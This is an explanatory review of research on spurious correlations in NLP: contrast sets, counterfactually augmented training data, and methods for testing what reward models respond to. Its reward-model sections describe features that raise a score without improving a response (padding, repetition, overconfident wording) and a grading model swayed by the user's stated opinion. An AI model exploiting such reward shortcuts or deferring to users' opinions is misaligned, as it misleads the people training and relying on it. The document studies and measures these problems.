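- *β*₊ is the share of positive sentences without negation, such as "the pizza was delicious". The others are like "the pizza was not disappointing".
- *β*₋ is the share of negative sentences without negation, such as "the pizza was disappointing". The others are like "the pizza was not delicious".

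The table gives the share of positive sentences among those containing each word, with "delicious" as the only positive adjective.

| *α* | *β*₊ | *β*₋ | "pizza" | "not" | "delicious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the top row, "pizza" predicts the sentiment, even though replacing it with "sushi" never changes the sentiment. Removing "not" or reversing the adjective always changes the sentiment, but neither word predicts it in the bottom row. Counting would therefore flag "pizza" in one dataset and miss "not" in another, although each word plays the same role in the sentence throughout.

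The second row is the most realistic. People don't negate most of what they write, and that alone makes "delicious" a strong sign of a positive sentence. This correlation arises even though no writer has discarded anything. Gardner and colleagues attribute artifacts to "bias and priming effects", which Eisenstein therefore considers too narrow an explanation. Only the bottom row satisfies Gardner and colleagues' condition for every word, and a richer grammar would need even more coincidences to satisfy it.

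He suggests concentrating on words like "pizza", which correlate with the label although changing them shouldn't affect it. These correlations are also the most likely to fail on other data, because other reviewers could easily prefer sushi but are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. Identifying such words requires knowledge of the task, for instance that a film review's sentiment shouldn't depend on who the actors are.

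This seems right for designing edits, since a tester can swap "pizza" for "sushi" and expect the same answer whatever the counts are. But the counts are still useful for checking a finished set, because an editor's overuse of "perfect" is a problem even though the word does express praise. Gardner and colleagues also have a narrower aim, to stop models from scoring well without combining words, and for that purpose "delicious" in the second row is a legitimate worry.

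### Testing whether a model relies on a word

A model's reliance on a word like "not" is hard to test, even when the tester knows the word's role. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features, such as a director's name, from necessary ones, such as a negation. A tester can replace a director's name and count any changed answer as a fault, but removing a negation should often change the answer, so a change doesn't show a fault. To find out whether a model relies on the negation alone, the tester has to keep it and edit the words around it, which introduces other features.

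Models often predict entailment when two sentences share many words. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on two sets of examples with high word overlap but no entailment. It got 93.6% right on examples from MNLI, the dataset it was trained on, but only 56.2% on HANS, a purpose-built challenge set. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

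Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine counting with edits. Their program finds patterns that correlate with a label, and GPT-4o then removes each pattern with a small edit meant to preserve the label. If the model's probability for that label falls by more than three points and the fall is statistically significant, they conclude that the model relies on the pattern. On MNLI, this test confirmed reliance on nine of ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. It did not confirm reliance for either model on the most strongly correlated pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. But the probability fell by about seven points on average across only 27 pairs, so the sample may have been too small for the fall to reach significance.

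On IMDb, the program found that 83% of the reviews containing "amazing", "astonishing" or "astonished" were positive. But none of the eight groups of sentiment words that it could test had a significant effect on BERT, and the average shift was 0.67 points. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that BERT doesn't use these words as shortcuts. But the edit has to keep the review positive, so other praise must remain or replace the word. BERT could still be relying on words of praise in general, which these edits can't test because removing all such words would change the label.

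## Crowdsourced edits for natural language inference: when small edits are too alike

Small edits can also serve as training data. A model trained on each text along with a slightly edited version that has a different label might learn which words matter and stop relying on artifacts. Researchers call this combination of original and edited texts counterfactually augmented data. The best-known example is for natural language inference, and researchers who later experimented with it found problems that also matter for robustness tests.

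### Five versions of each example

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit examples from SNLI. Each edit had to make a new label fit, keep the text coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. For each original, workers edited the premise twice and the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. For example, with a premise describing a woman washing dishes on a river bank, a worker changed the neutral hypothesis "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" to an entailed one by deleting "while camping". Other workers checked the labels, and the team discarded about 9% of the data. The training set has about 1,670 originals and 6,660 edits.

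Kaushik and colleagues hoped that changing only what the label depends on would separate the real signals from the spurious ones. The premise edits achieve this for the words of the hypothesis, because each hypothesis then appears once with each of the three labels. A classifier that sees only hypotheses gives the same answer all three times. If it was right about the original, it must be wrong about both edited premises, and otherwise it gets one of the two right. The classifier trained on all of SNLI scored 69.0% on the originals, so it should score (100 − 69.0)/2 = 15.5% on the edited premises. It scored 15.4%.

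The table shows the accuracy of BERT, in percent, after training on different data.

| Training data | Originals | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| 1,670 originals and 6,660 edits | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

In a training set of 8,300 examples, including the edits raised accuracy on edited premises by 20 points and lowered it on the originals by 4.3 points. But the same process produced the edits in the training and test sets, so the gain could come from learning the workers' habits. The team tested sentiment models on other kinds of text but reported no such test for inference. BERT trained on film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews when half of its training reviews were edits, compared with 80.0% when it was trained on the same number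 of unedited reviews.

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 originals and edits combined, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, and on the originals alone. They tested each model on MNLI, whose premises come from many kinds of text. Adding the edits to the originals helped, but adding the same number of ordinary examples helped just as much. The edited set was also less varied, with about 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, so Huang and colleagues saw no obvious value in collecting such edits for training.

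### Why a relevant word can come to look spurious

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose a premise describes two children eating pizza, and a worker changes the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" into a contradiction by replacing "eating" with "drinking". The word "two" now appears under both labels. A model trained on many such pairs can learn to rely on the verb and ignore the number, and it will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three". Having the same words under both labels keeps a model from using them as shortcuts in a contrast set, but in training it can also teach the model to ignore those words when they matter.

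Joshi and He work this out for a linear model, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of features. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and each feature equals *y* times a fixed mean, plus noise with variance 1. Some features are relevant, meaning their relationship to the label holds in any data, and the rest are spurious.

If the editors change every relevant feature to the value typical of the opposite label, the spurious features stay the same while the label changes. The spurious features then no longer correlate with the label over the whole set, so the model gives them zero weight, as Kaushik and colleagues hoped. But if the editors change only some of the relevant features, the model also gives zero weight to the relevant features they left unchanged.

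Partial editing therefore removes some useful information along with the spurious correlations. Let *a* be the squared length of the edited features' mean vector, with the total for all relevant features set to 1, so that *a* is the share of the relevant signal that the editors changed. The spurious signal also has a strength of 1. Joshi and He measure how far each model's predictions are from those of a model that uses exactly the relevant features, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. They conclude that partial editing is worse than no editing when

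*a* < (1 + √13)/6 ≈ 0.767

This threshold is too high, because one step of the proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited relevant features, which arises because both depend on the label. With that term included, the error is (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)) for partial editing and 1/6 for no editing, so the threshold is one half. At *a* = 0.3, for example, the error is 0.27 with partial editing and 0.17 with no editing. The general point still holds. If the spurious signal has strength *b* instead of 1, the threshold becomes 1/(1 + *b*), so the weaker the spurious correlations are, the larger the share of relevant features the edits have to cover.

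Two later papers, *Improving the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models* (2023) and *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (2023), call this effect myopia.

### Training on one type of edit and testing on another

Real text isn't divided into features, so Joshi and He sorted the crowd workers' edits into six types. They did the same for a separate crowdsourced set of edited BoolQ questions. The counts include both texts in each pair, so a count of 200 texts represents 100 edits.

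| Edit type | Example | SNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase replaced | "saw" to "had just met" | 2,760 | 1,866 |
| Word replaced | "swimming" to "running" | 1,568 | 1,737 |
| Words inserted | "tall" added before "man" | 1,462 | 536 |
| Words deleted | "lazy" removed before "person" | 562 | 44 |
| Quantity changed | "many children" to "three children" | 344 | 414 |
| Negation changed | "not" added or removed | 200 | 683 |

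They then trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI originals and 700 edits of a single type, and tested it on every type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 unedited examples. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity | Negation | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
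| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions gave the best score on insertions but scored 55.0% on negation, compared with 69.3% for training on unedited data. The negation test has only 80 items, so the difference is about eleven items, and repeating the training doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having so few. The losses on word replacement and quantity are smaller but were measured on more items, 406 and 206 respectively.

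An appendix to the paper weakens the broader claim. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples of training data. Training on insertions still lowered accuracy on four of the five other types of edit, but training on either word or phrase replacements now beat the unedited baseline on all six types. The theory's prediction therefore held up well only for insertions, possibly because replacements affect many different parts of a sentence, while insertions mostly add details.

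The loss also depends on the share of edits in the training data. When edits made up 10% of 7,000 examples, the model trained with insertions scored 77.3% on negation, the same as the baseline trained without edits. On BoolQ, where edits were about 7% of the training data, training on replacements helped with most other types of edit. A small share of similar edits seems to do little harm if the ordinary examples are varied.

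When Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and added one edit type at a time, accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of types. The edited SNLI data beat ordinary data only in sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. In larger sets ordinary data did better, presumably because further edits repeated the same few patterns. The effect of training on edits instead of unedited examples also depended on the model. It raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

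### How the edits strengthened two artifacts

The workers' habits also added to artifacts that SNLI already had. Original hypotheses containing "no", "not" or "n't" were most often labeled contradiction, and Joshi and He found that including the edits made this label even more common among such hypotheses. When Kaushik and colleagues' workers changed an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, "no" was one of the ten words they added most often. Edits classified as negation are only 3% of the total, but an edit that adds "no" can also count as an insertion or a replacement.

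The second artifact links word overlap with entailment. When more than 90% of a hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, the label was usually entailment, and the edits made this more common as well. The instruction to change little may have contributed. Deleting whatever the premise doesn't support is a quick way to make a hypothesis follow from it, and the words that remain tend to appear in the premise too. In the dishwashing example, the deletion raises the share of hypothesis words found in the premise from 6 of 9 to 5 of 7. Workers editing a premise can likewise copy the missing details from the hypothesis.

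To test whether models learned the negation artifact, Joshi and He used the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to each hypothesis. RoBERTa scored 57.5% after training on unedited SNLI examples and 49.6% after training on the edited data. On MNLI hypotheses that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, its accuracy was 63.3% with the unedited data and 55.7% with the edited data.

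The stress-test result alone can't establish the cause, since adding harmless phrases without a negation also lowered accuracy considerably in Naik and colleagues' original experiments. The MNLI result avoids this problem because nobody added anything to the sentences. But RoBERTa also lost 3.8 points on MNLI as a whole after training on the edited data, so a general loss of accuracy may account for about half of the 7.6-point fall.

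Huang and colleagues provide some additional support. On most of the stress tests and other diagnostic sets, their model trained with edits did about as well as the one trained on ordinary data. It did worse on the negation test, where it scored below even the model trained on the 1,670 originals alone. Adding nearly 6,700 examples made the model worse at handling this phrase, which is hard to explain unless the cause is specific to negation.

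The evidence for word overlap comes only from counting labels. Models trained on either kind of data correctly classified less than 10% of the HANS examples without entailment. With scores that low, the test could hardly show whether the edits had made models rely more on word overlap.

### Larger and more varied edits

When small edits are too alike, researchers can vary them or make them larger. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) tries to vary them by giving the editor new words. It searches a large collection of text for sentences likely to have the opposite label, then passes their main words to GPT-3, a language model from 2020, which uses some of them to edit the original.

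In one example, the premise entails the hypothesis "My taxes are $135." GPT-3 alone changed this to "My taxes are not $135." *CORE*'s search found a sentence about someone's sister who spent over $2,000 on a computer that she'll "probably never use." Given words from that sentence, GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135." Across the MNLI edits, GPT-3 alone produced 1,400 negations and *CORE* produced 691.

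Dixit and colleagues added about 9,500 edits to the full MNLI training set and trained DeBERTa, another small language model. The *CORE* edits raised its accuracy on HANS from 68.2% to 72.6%, while GPT-3's own edits lowered it to 64.4%. This fits the view that repeated simple edits strengthen shortcuts. On SNLI, though, *CORE* added only half a point. When they replaced their trained search program with an ordinary keyword search, accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5%, so variety from the search was not enough by itself.

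For sentiment analysis, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed much larger changes. Its program keeps the things a sentence mentions, such as "film" and "source material", and uses a language model tuned to the opposite sentiment to write a new sentence around them. The new sentence can begin with just the original's first word or with its longest neutral opening. In one original, the writer had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game but "can't wait to buy it for ps2". An older program that swaps words for their antonyms changed "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", which left the review positive. The new program kept the opening and ended the sentence with "i can't recommend it for ps2 or xbox".

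The table compares RoBERTa's accuracy after training on different edits of IMDb sentences. Each training set has 8,173 sentences, of which 2,203 are edits in every row but the first.

| Edits in training | SST-2 film reviews | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Expert contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| Antonym swaps | 89.2 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 89.4 |
| New sentence, first word kept | 92.1 | 78.9 | 94.9 | 91.8 | 88.2 |
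| New sentence, neutral opening kept | 92.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| Crowd workers' small edits | 91.0 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 92.8 |

The larger edits usually did better than the antonym swaps. But the crowd workers' small edits matched or beat the larger edits on Twitter, Amazon and the contrast sets, so the results count more against crude automatic edits than against small ones. When Howard and colleagues stopped requiring edits to keep the original's subject matter, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. They conclude that the best edits for training lie somewhere between minimal edits and unrelated new sentences.

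*CORE* also gave the largest improvement on data unlike its training reviews. Accuracy on SST-2 was 84.6% after training without edits, 88.2% with the crowd workers' edits and 90.8% with *CORE*. On Gardner and colleagues' expert contrast sets, the crowd workers' edits again did best, with 86.7% against 84.6% for *CORE*. In both studies, training on small human edits helped most on tests made of small human edits.

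### Edits written by newer language models

Language models have since made such edits much cheaper, but their edits can still rely on negation. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B to edit inference examples in six languages. The models often just added "not", especially in English and German, and this frequently failed to change the label. Only 43% to 51% of the English edits changed the prediction of the classifier under study.

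Wang and colleagues found that adding Llama's edits to the original training data in all six languages raised the score of a multilingual version of BERT from 72.2% to 74.6% in English but lowered it from 59.0% to 55.2% in Swahili. As in Huang and colleagues' experiment, some of the English gain could come simply from having more data.

*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) addresses the failed edits by giving the editing model feedback, including the classifier's confidence, so that it can try again. The paper reports large gains from training on the resulting edits. This makes sense for training, but the edits in a test made this way would be tailored to one classifier's weaknesses, which is the problem Gardner and colleagues warned about.

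In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) went back to editing only the premise. GPT-5-mini changed as few words as possible, and two language models had to approve each edit. In SNLI, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was a contradiction. After editing, half were contradictions and half were entailments.

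That balance is incomplete, because "nobody is" still never appears with neutral, the task's third label. The program never edits an example to make it neutral, while Kaushik and colleagues had workers write an edit for each of the two labels an example didn't already have. *CORE* leaves out neutral examples, as does *SALAD* (2025), another method that trains on edits by a language model. Both only turn entailments into contradictions or contradictions into entailments.

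Román Jaimes trained the language model ELECTRA-Small on SNLI and then on the edited pairs. After the second step, it labeled both versions correctly in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%, but its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled in each round of training, kept the whole gain and left ordinary accuracy at 88.4%. This agrees with Joshi and He's finding that ordinary examples limit the harm. However, the test pairs came from the same editing program as the training pairs and targeted the same kinds of phrases, so the improvement may not extend to other edits.

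Ravuru and Srivastava avoid this problem by using edits only to find which patterns a model relies on. They then retrain the model's last layer on unedited examples, balanced so that each of those patterns appears equally often with every label. This raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

### What carries over to test sets

The case for varied edits is strongest for training, because a model trained on edits may learn to ignore whatever they left unchanged. A model doesn't learn from a test, which is meant to identify what caused a change in the answer, and larger edits make the cause harder to identify. Huang and colleagues therefore still recommend small edits for evaluation, despite their negative results for training.

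Wrong labels also do much less harm in training data than in test data. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of their edits and found that about 40% had the wrong label, yet adding the edits to the training data still improved the model. A perfect model would score only about 60% on a test with those labels. Howard and colleagues checked a sample of their sentences with a neutral opening and found that only about half had changed sentiment. They advise against using these sentences for evaluation without checking them.

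But a test made of small edits can still cover too few types of edit. On a test of only insertions, Joshi and He's insertion-trained model would beat the unedited baseline, 79.3% to 74.9%. On a test of only negations, it would lose, 55.0% to 69.3%. An overall average can also hide such a loss. If negations made up 3% of a test, as they do in the crowd workers' edits, a 14-point loss on them would lower the total score by only 0.4 points. Testers therefore need enough items of each type to report separate scores.

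Edits that share a cue, such as an added "no", can also reward a model for using it, especially if its training data came from editors with the same habit. Including edits that add the cue without changing the label helps by lowering edit sensitivity. For example, if the premise and hypothesis are both "The street is empty", an editor could change the hypothesis to "The street is empty, with no cars on it", which adds "no" and is still entailed. Changing "The street has few cars" to "The street has no cars" is less clear, because readers may disagree about whether "few" can include none.

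## Reward models tested with rewritten responses

Developers training an assistant need a score for every response it writes, which is more than people can rate by hand, so they train a reward model that takes a request and a response and returns a single score for the response's quality. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, describe it as a language model modified to output a score. It is trained on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. The usual method subtracts the second response's score from the first's to get *d*, and treats 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)) as the probability that a person would choose the first response. Only differences between scores matter, and a difference of 2.0 corresponds to a probability of 88%.

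A reward model can learn spurious correlations from these choices. If people tend to prefer longer responses because they contain more information, the model may learn to reward length itself. An assistant trained to earn high scores will then write longer responses, whether or not they are more helpful. To check for this, a tester needs two responses that differ only in the attribute being tested. Helpfulness and complexity usually depend on the whole response, so testers often ask a language model to rewrite it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes rewrites that change only the intended attribute as out of reach and treats the language model's rewrites as approximations.

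*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes rewriting each response twice to correct for errors in the rewrites. The paper was presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

### What else a rewriting model changes

Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to change one attribute of a response and nothing else. It often changed other things anyway:

- It corrected typos in film reviews without being asked.
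- When it shortened a review, it also removed the HTML tags.
- When it lengthened a casual question about orcs, "the last time" became "the last occasion on which".
- When it made the one-word response "Drama" more complex, it wrote a long sentence about drama's "myriad forms and multifaceted expressions".
- When it made a list about a criminal justice degree more negative, it changed what the degree "is able to" do into what it "is unable to" do.

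Some texts can't be sensibly rewritten to have the requested attribute. For example, after two rewrites, a neutral question about folding clothes became one about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues read samples to find such cases, and they excluded this question's dataset from their main results.

### Naive, single-rewrite and double-rewrite estimates

The simplest estimate of an attribute's effect on reward uses no rewrites. It is the average reward of responses with the attribute minus the average reward of responses without it, which Reber and colleagues call the naive estimator. If helpful responses also tend to be longer, a reward model that rewards only length will seem to reward helpfulness.

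A single-rewrite estimate compares each response with a rewritten version that has the opposite attribute. Reber and colleagues' double-rewrite estimate rewrites that version again to switch the attribute back, then compares the two rewrites. In the table, *R* is the reward, and each formula subtracts the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it.

| Estimate | Original has the attribute | Original lacks the attribute |
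|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | *R*(original) − *R*(attribute removed) | *R*(attribute added) − *R*(original) |
| Double rewrite | *R*(removed, then added back) − *R*(removed) | *R*(added) − *R*(added, then removed) |

The effect for each group is the average over the responses in its column, and the overall effect is the average over all responses. The effect can differ between the two groups, because making a good response worse may change its reward more than making a poor one better.

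In one example, the attribute is whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should have no effect on the reward. The team added typos to 30% of the words in a review, so that it began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o dropped the opening words to make the review start with a consonant, but it also fixed the typos. When it rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, it put "It was" back.

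| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | no | no | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | yes | no | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the reward. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues define the error of a rewrite as its reward minus the reward of a perfect rewrite, one that changes only the target attribute:

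*ε* = *R*(actual rewrite) − *R*(perfect rewrite)

A perfect rewrite of the review above would have kept the typos and would presumably have scored about −7.6, so the error is about +2.0. Testers can't normally calculate this error, because they don't have a perfect rewrite to score.

The correction depends on dividing a response's features into three groups. *W* is the target attribute, *Z* covers features that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and *ξ* covers features that it may change, such as spelling. Reber and colleagues then make two assumptions:

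1. The reward is a sum, *g*(*W*, *Z*) + *h*(*ξ*), so the effect of spelling and similar features doesn't depend on the rest of the response.
2. Each rewrite replaces *ξ* with a random draw from a single distribution. This distribution depends on the rewriting model, but not on the original text or on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute.

Suppose a response has the attribute. Its changeable features are *v* in the original, *ξ*₁ after one rewrite and *ξ*₂ after two. The estimates are then

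single = [*g*(1, *Z*) − *g*(0, *Z*)] + *h*(*v*) − *h*(*ξ*₁)

double = [*g*(1, *Z*) − *g*(0, *Z*)] + *h*(*ξ*₂) − *h*(*ξ*₁)

The part in brackets is the true effect. Because *ξ*₁ and *ξ*₂ come from the same distribution, *h*(*ξ*₂) − *h*(*ξ*₁) averages to zero over many responses. The difference *h*(*v*) − *h*(*ξ*₁) generally doesn't, because *v* comes from the original writer and *ξ*₁ from GPT-4o. The rewrite of the rewrite is therefore a kind of matched control, since GPT-4o wrote both texts in the comparison.

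The formulas also show when single rewrites distort the estimate most. If GPT-4o's corrections raise the reward, they lower the estimate for responses that have the attribute and raise it for responses that lack it. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are equally large and have equally bad spelling, but not if the typos are mostly in one group.

### Tests with a known answer

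Reber and colleagues tested this case by adding typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. They scored the reviews with the reward model FsfairX and varied the share of misspelled words. As that share rose, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more negative, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

Their other test treated a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, as the reward model and measured the effect of a review's length. The true effect should be small and should not depend on which reviews the tester selects. They made a series of datasets from about 9,000 IMDb reviews, raising the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100%. The naive estimate changed greatly as this share rose. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downward, and the double-rewrite estimate barely moved. The drift could arise if GPT-4o made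 positive reviews slightly more positive and negative ones slightly more negative each time it rewrote them.

The typo test is the harder test for single rewrites, but it suits the double-rewrite method well because GPT-4o corrects spelling whether it adds or removes an opening vowel. This makes the second assumption nearly true. The assumption is much less secure for attributes such as helpfulness.

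### The effect of length in real reward models

On several high-scoring reward models, the naive method gave much larger estimates than the double-rewrite method for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller estimates for the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. They also examined a model from the company NCSOFT, whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including length bias. The double-rewrite estimates suggest that its length bias fell less than it first appears, and that the model may now penalize complexity.

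The paper prints eight randomly chosen answers to questions from the dataset ELI5, along with their rewards from a model called ArmoRM. The average effect of length on these eight is 0.019 with single rewrites and 0.002 with double rewrites. Most of the difference comes from the four short answers, which people had written casually. Their rewards rose by 0.025 on average after GPT-4o lengthened them and shortened them again. Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but one would expect this pattern if the reward model favored GPT-4o's style.

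An assistant trained with the reward model may still write long responses, even if length itself has only a small effect on the reward. GPT-4o had instructions to change only the length, so it mostly added words without adding information. The reward model may score padded responses only slightly higher but score responses much higher for the extra information that long answers usually contain. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't show how a reward model's sensitivities affect the assistant trained with it.

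### When errors depend on the direction of the rewrite

The second assumption fails if adding an attribute changes different things from removing it. Let *h*₁ be the average of *h*(*ξ*) after rewrites that add the attribute, and *h*₀ the average after rewrites that remove it. The double-rewrite estimate is too high by *h*₁ − *h*₀. This error is the same whether or not the original had the attribute, so it doesn't average out.

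The list about the criminal justice degree shows how this can happen. Its reward was 0.107 originally, 0.039 after GPT-4o made it negative and 0.109 after GPT-4o made it positive again. The double-rewrite method attributes the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites to sentiment. But the negative version also says that the degree can't do what the original says it can, so the reward model may have given it a lower reward for being wrong. This one item accounts for about a third of the total estimated effect in the ten sentiment examples printed from that dataset.

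Rewrites that delete content cause errors too. In another example, a user asked for hit songs from the early 2000s, and the original response listed five.

| Version | Content | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | five songs with artists and chart positions | 0.102 |
| Made less helpful | one sentence introducing a list, but no songs | 0.059 |
| Made helpful again | a friendlier introduction, still no songs | 0.068 |

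GPT-4o could not restore songs that were no longer in the text. The estimated effect of helpfulness is 0.043 with a single rewrite and 0.009 with a double rewrite, but here the single-rewrite estimate is probably closer to the truth. The same thing seems to happen in other examples. Seven of the paper's eight helpfulness examples start from a response labeled helpful, and their estimates average 0.038 with single rewrites and almost exactly zero with double rewrites. The low double-rewrite estimates for helpfulness on real reward models may therefore come partly from lost content, not only from removing the naive method's bias.

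A tester can look for such problems by comparing each original with its double rewrite, since both should have the same attribute. Reber and colleagues credit Nikolaos Ignatiadis with the idea for this check. It would catch the missing songs, because the reward fell from 0.102 to 0.068. It would miss the error in the degree example, because the false claim appears only in the first rewrite, and the original and the double rewrite have nearly the same reward.

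The errors can also cancel when the second assumption is false. In one review full of typos, GPT-4o corrected only the first sentence, so the spelling after the rewrite still depended on the original. But both rewrites contained the same remaining typos and received almost equal rewards (0.0618 and 0.0620). The method requires only that *h*(*ξ*) have the same average in the two texts it compares.

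The first assumption, that the reward is a sum, can fail on its own. Suppose a reward model scores helpful responses 1.0 higher than unhelpful ones when the spelling is good, but only 0.2 higher when it is bad. The double-rewrite method compares texts that GPT-4o has corrected, so its estimate of the effect will be 1.0 even if most of the original responses are badly spelled. That may be acceptable if the reward model will mostly score text from other language models, which rarely contains typos.

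*VoirDire* requires only that unintended effects be small compared with the change the tester wants to measure, which is a weaker standard than perfect cancellation. Even this standard is hard to meet when the true effect is small, as it seems to be for length.

### Edits around a few short phrases

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, try to keep the edits small. They train a language model to compare two responses and suggest what the reward model may favor in the higher-scored one, such as answering directly before giving context. Another model tests each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scored response and removing it from the higher-scored one. A suggestion passes if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward.

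Before any editing, a model checks that the feature is clearly present in the higher-scored response and absent or much weaker in the other. It then copies up to five short phrases from each response as evidence. The editing model focuses on those phrases and changes other text only where it has to. It is also instructed not to correct mistakes or make general improvements, which addresses the problem that GPT-4o had with typos.

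On FsfairX, 48.4% of the suggestions from the most successful version of *RewardExplainer* passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of those from GPT-4o. Any change in the right direction counts, however small, so an edit that moved the reward up or down at random would pass both tests a quarter of the time. He and colleagues don't report how often harmless edits pass, so it's hard to tell how many of the successful suggestions describe something the reward model responds to.

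He and colleagues also used their system to find features that might raise a response's score without improving the response. From 50 pairs of responses scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, they identified six, including needless repetition and overconfident wording. They then added such features to the worse response in each of several hundred pairs and trained reward models to keep preferring the better one. This training raised FsfairX's score from 70.2% to 77.8% on RewardHackBench, which tests whether superficial features can mislead a reward model. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%.

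### Exact sentence edits and judged rewrites

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) make the smallest edits in this group of studies, in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. To stop a model from relying on a known shortcut, such as a user's stated opinion, they make one version of the text for each value of the shortcut, run the model on every version and average its predictions. These versions can also serve as a robustness test.

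In one task, a model judges whether the solution to a mathematics problem is correct. The last sentence of the prompt says that the user thinks the solution is correct, thinks it is incorrect, or is unsure. Ordinary code swaps these sentences and leaves everything else the same. All three are six or seven words long and appear in the same position, so length and position are unlikely to explain a change in the prediction.

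In the other task, a model decides whether a biography describes an attorney or a paralegal, and the shortcut is gender. Pronouns, first names, titles and e-mail addresses can reveal gender, so Claude Opus rewrites the biographies. Claude Sonnet judges each rewrite, and software runs five checks, including whether the gender markers match the request and whether the word count is between 0.75 and 1.3 times the original. If Claude Sonnet rejects a rewrite, Claude Opus can correct it once, and rewrites that still fail are discarded. The test set includes only paralegal biographies that Claude Opus could write for a man, for a woman and without any gender, so the hardest cases are missing.

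Matton and colleagues trained six models on data with a strong link between the shortcut and the label, then tested them on data with the link reversed. They also tested the models without this training. The table shows the AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a random item from one class higher than a random item from the other. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| | Mathematics | Occupation |
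|---|---|---|
| Trained on the shortcut, original text | 0.062 | 0.271 |
| Trained on the shortcut, average over versions | 0.700 | 0.913 |
| No such training, original text | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| No such training, average over versions | 0.609 | 0.792 |

Without the extra training, gender made little difference to the predicted occupation, but the user's opinion had a large effect on the grading.

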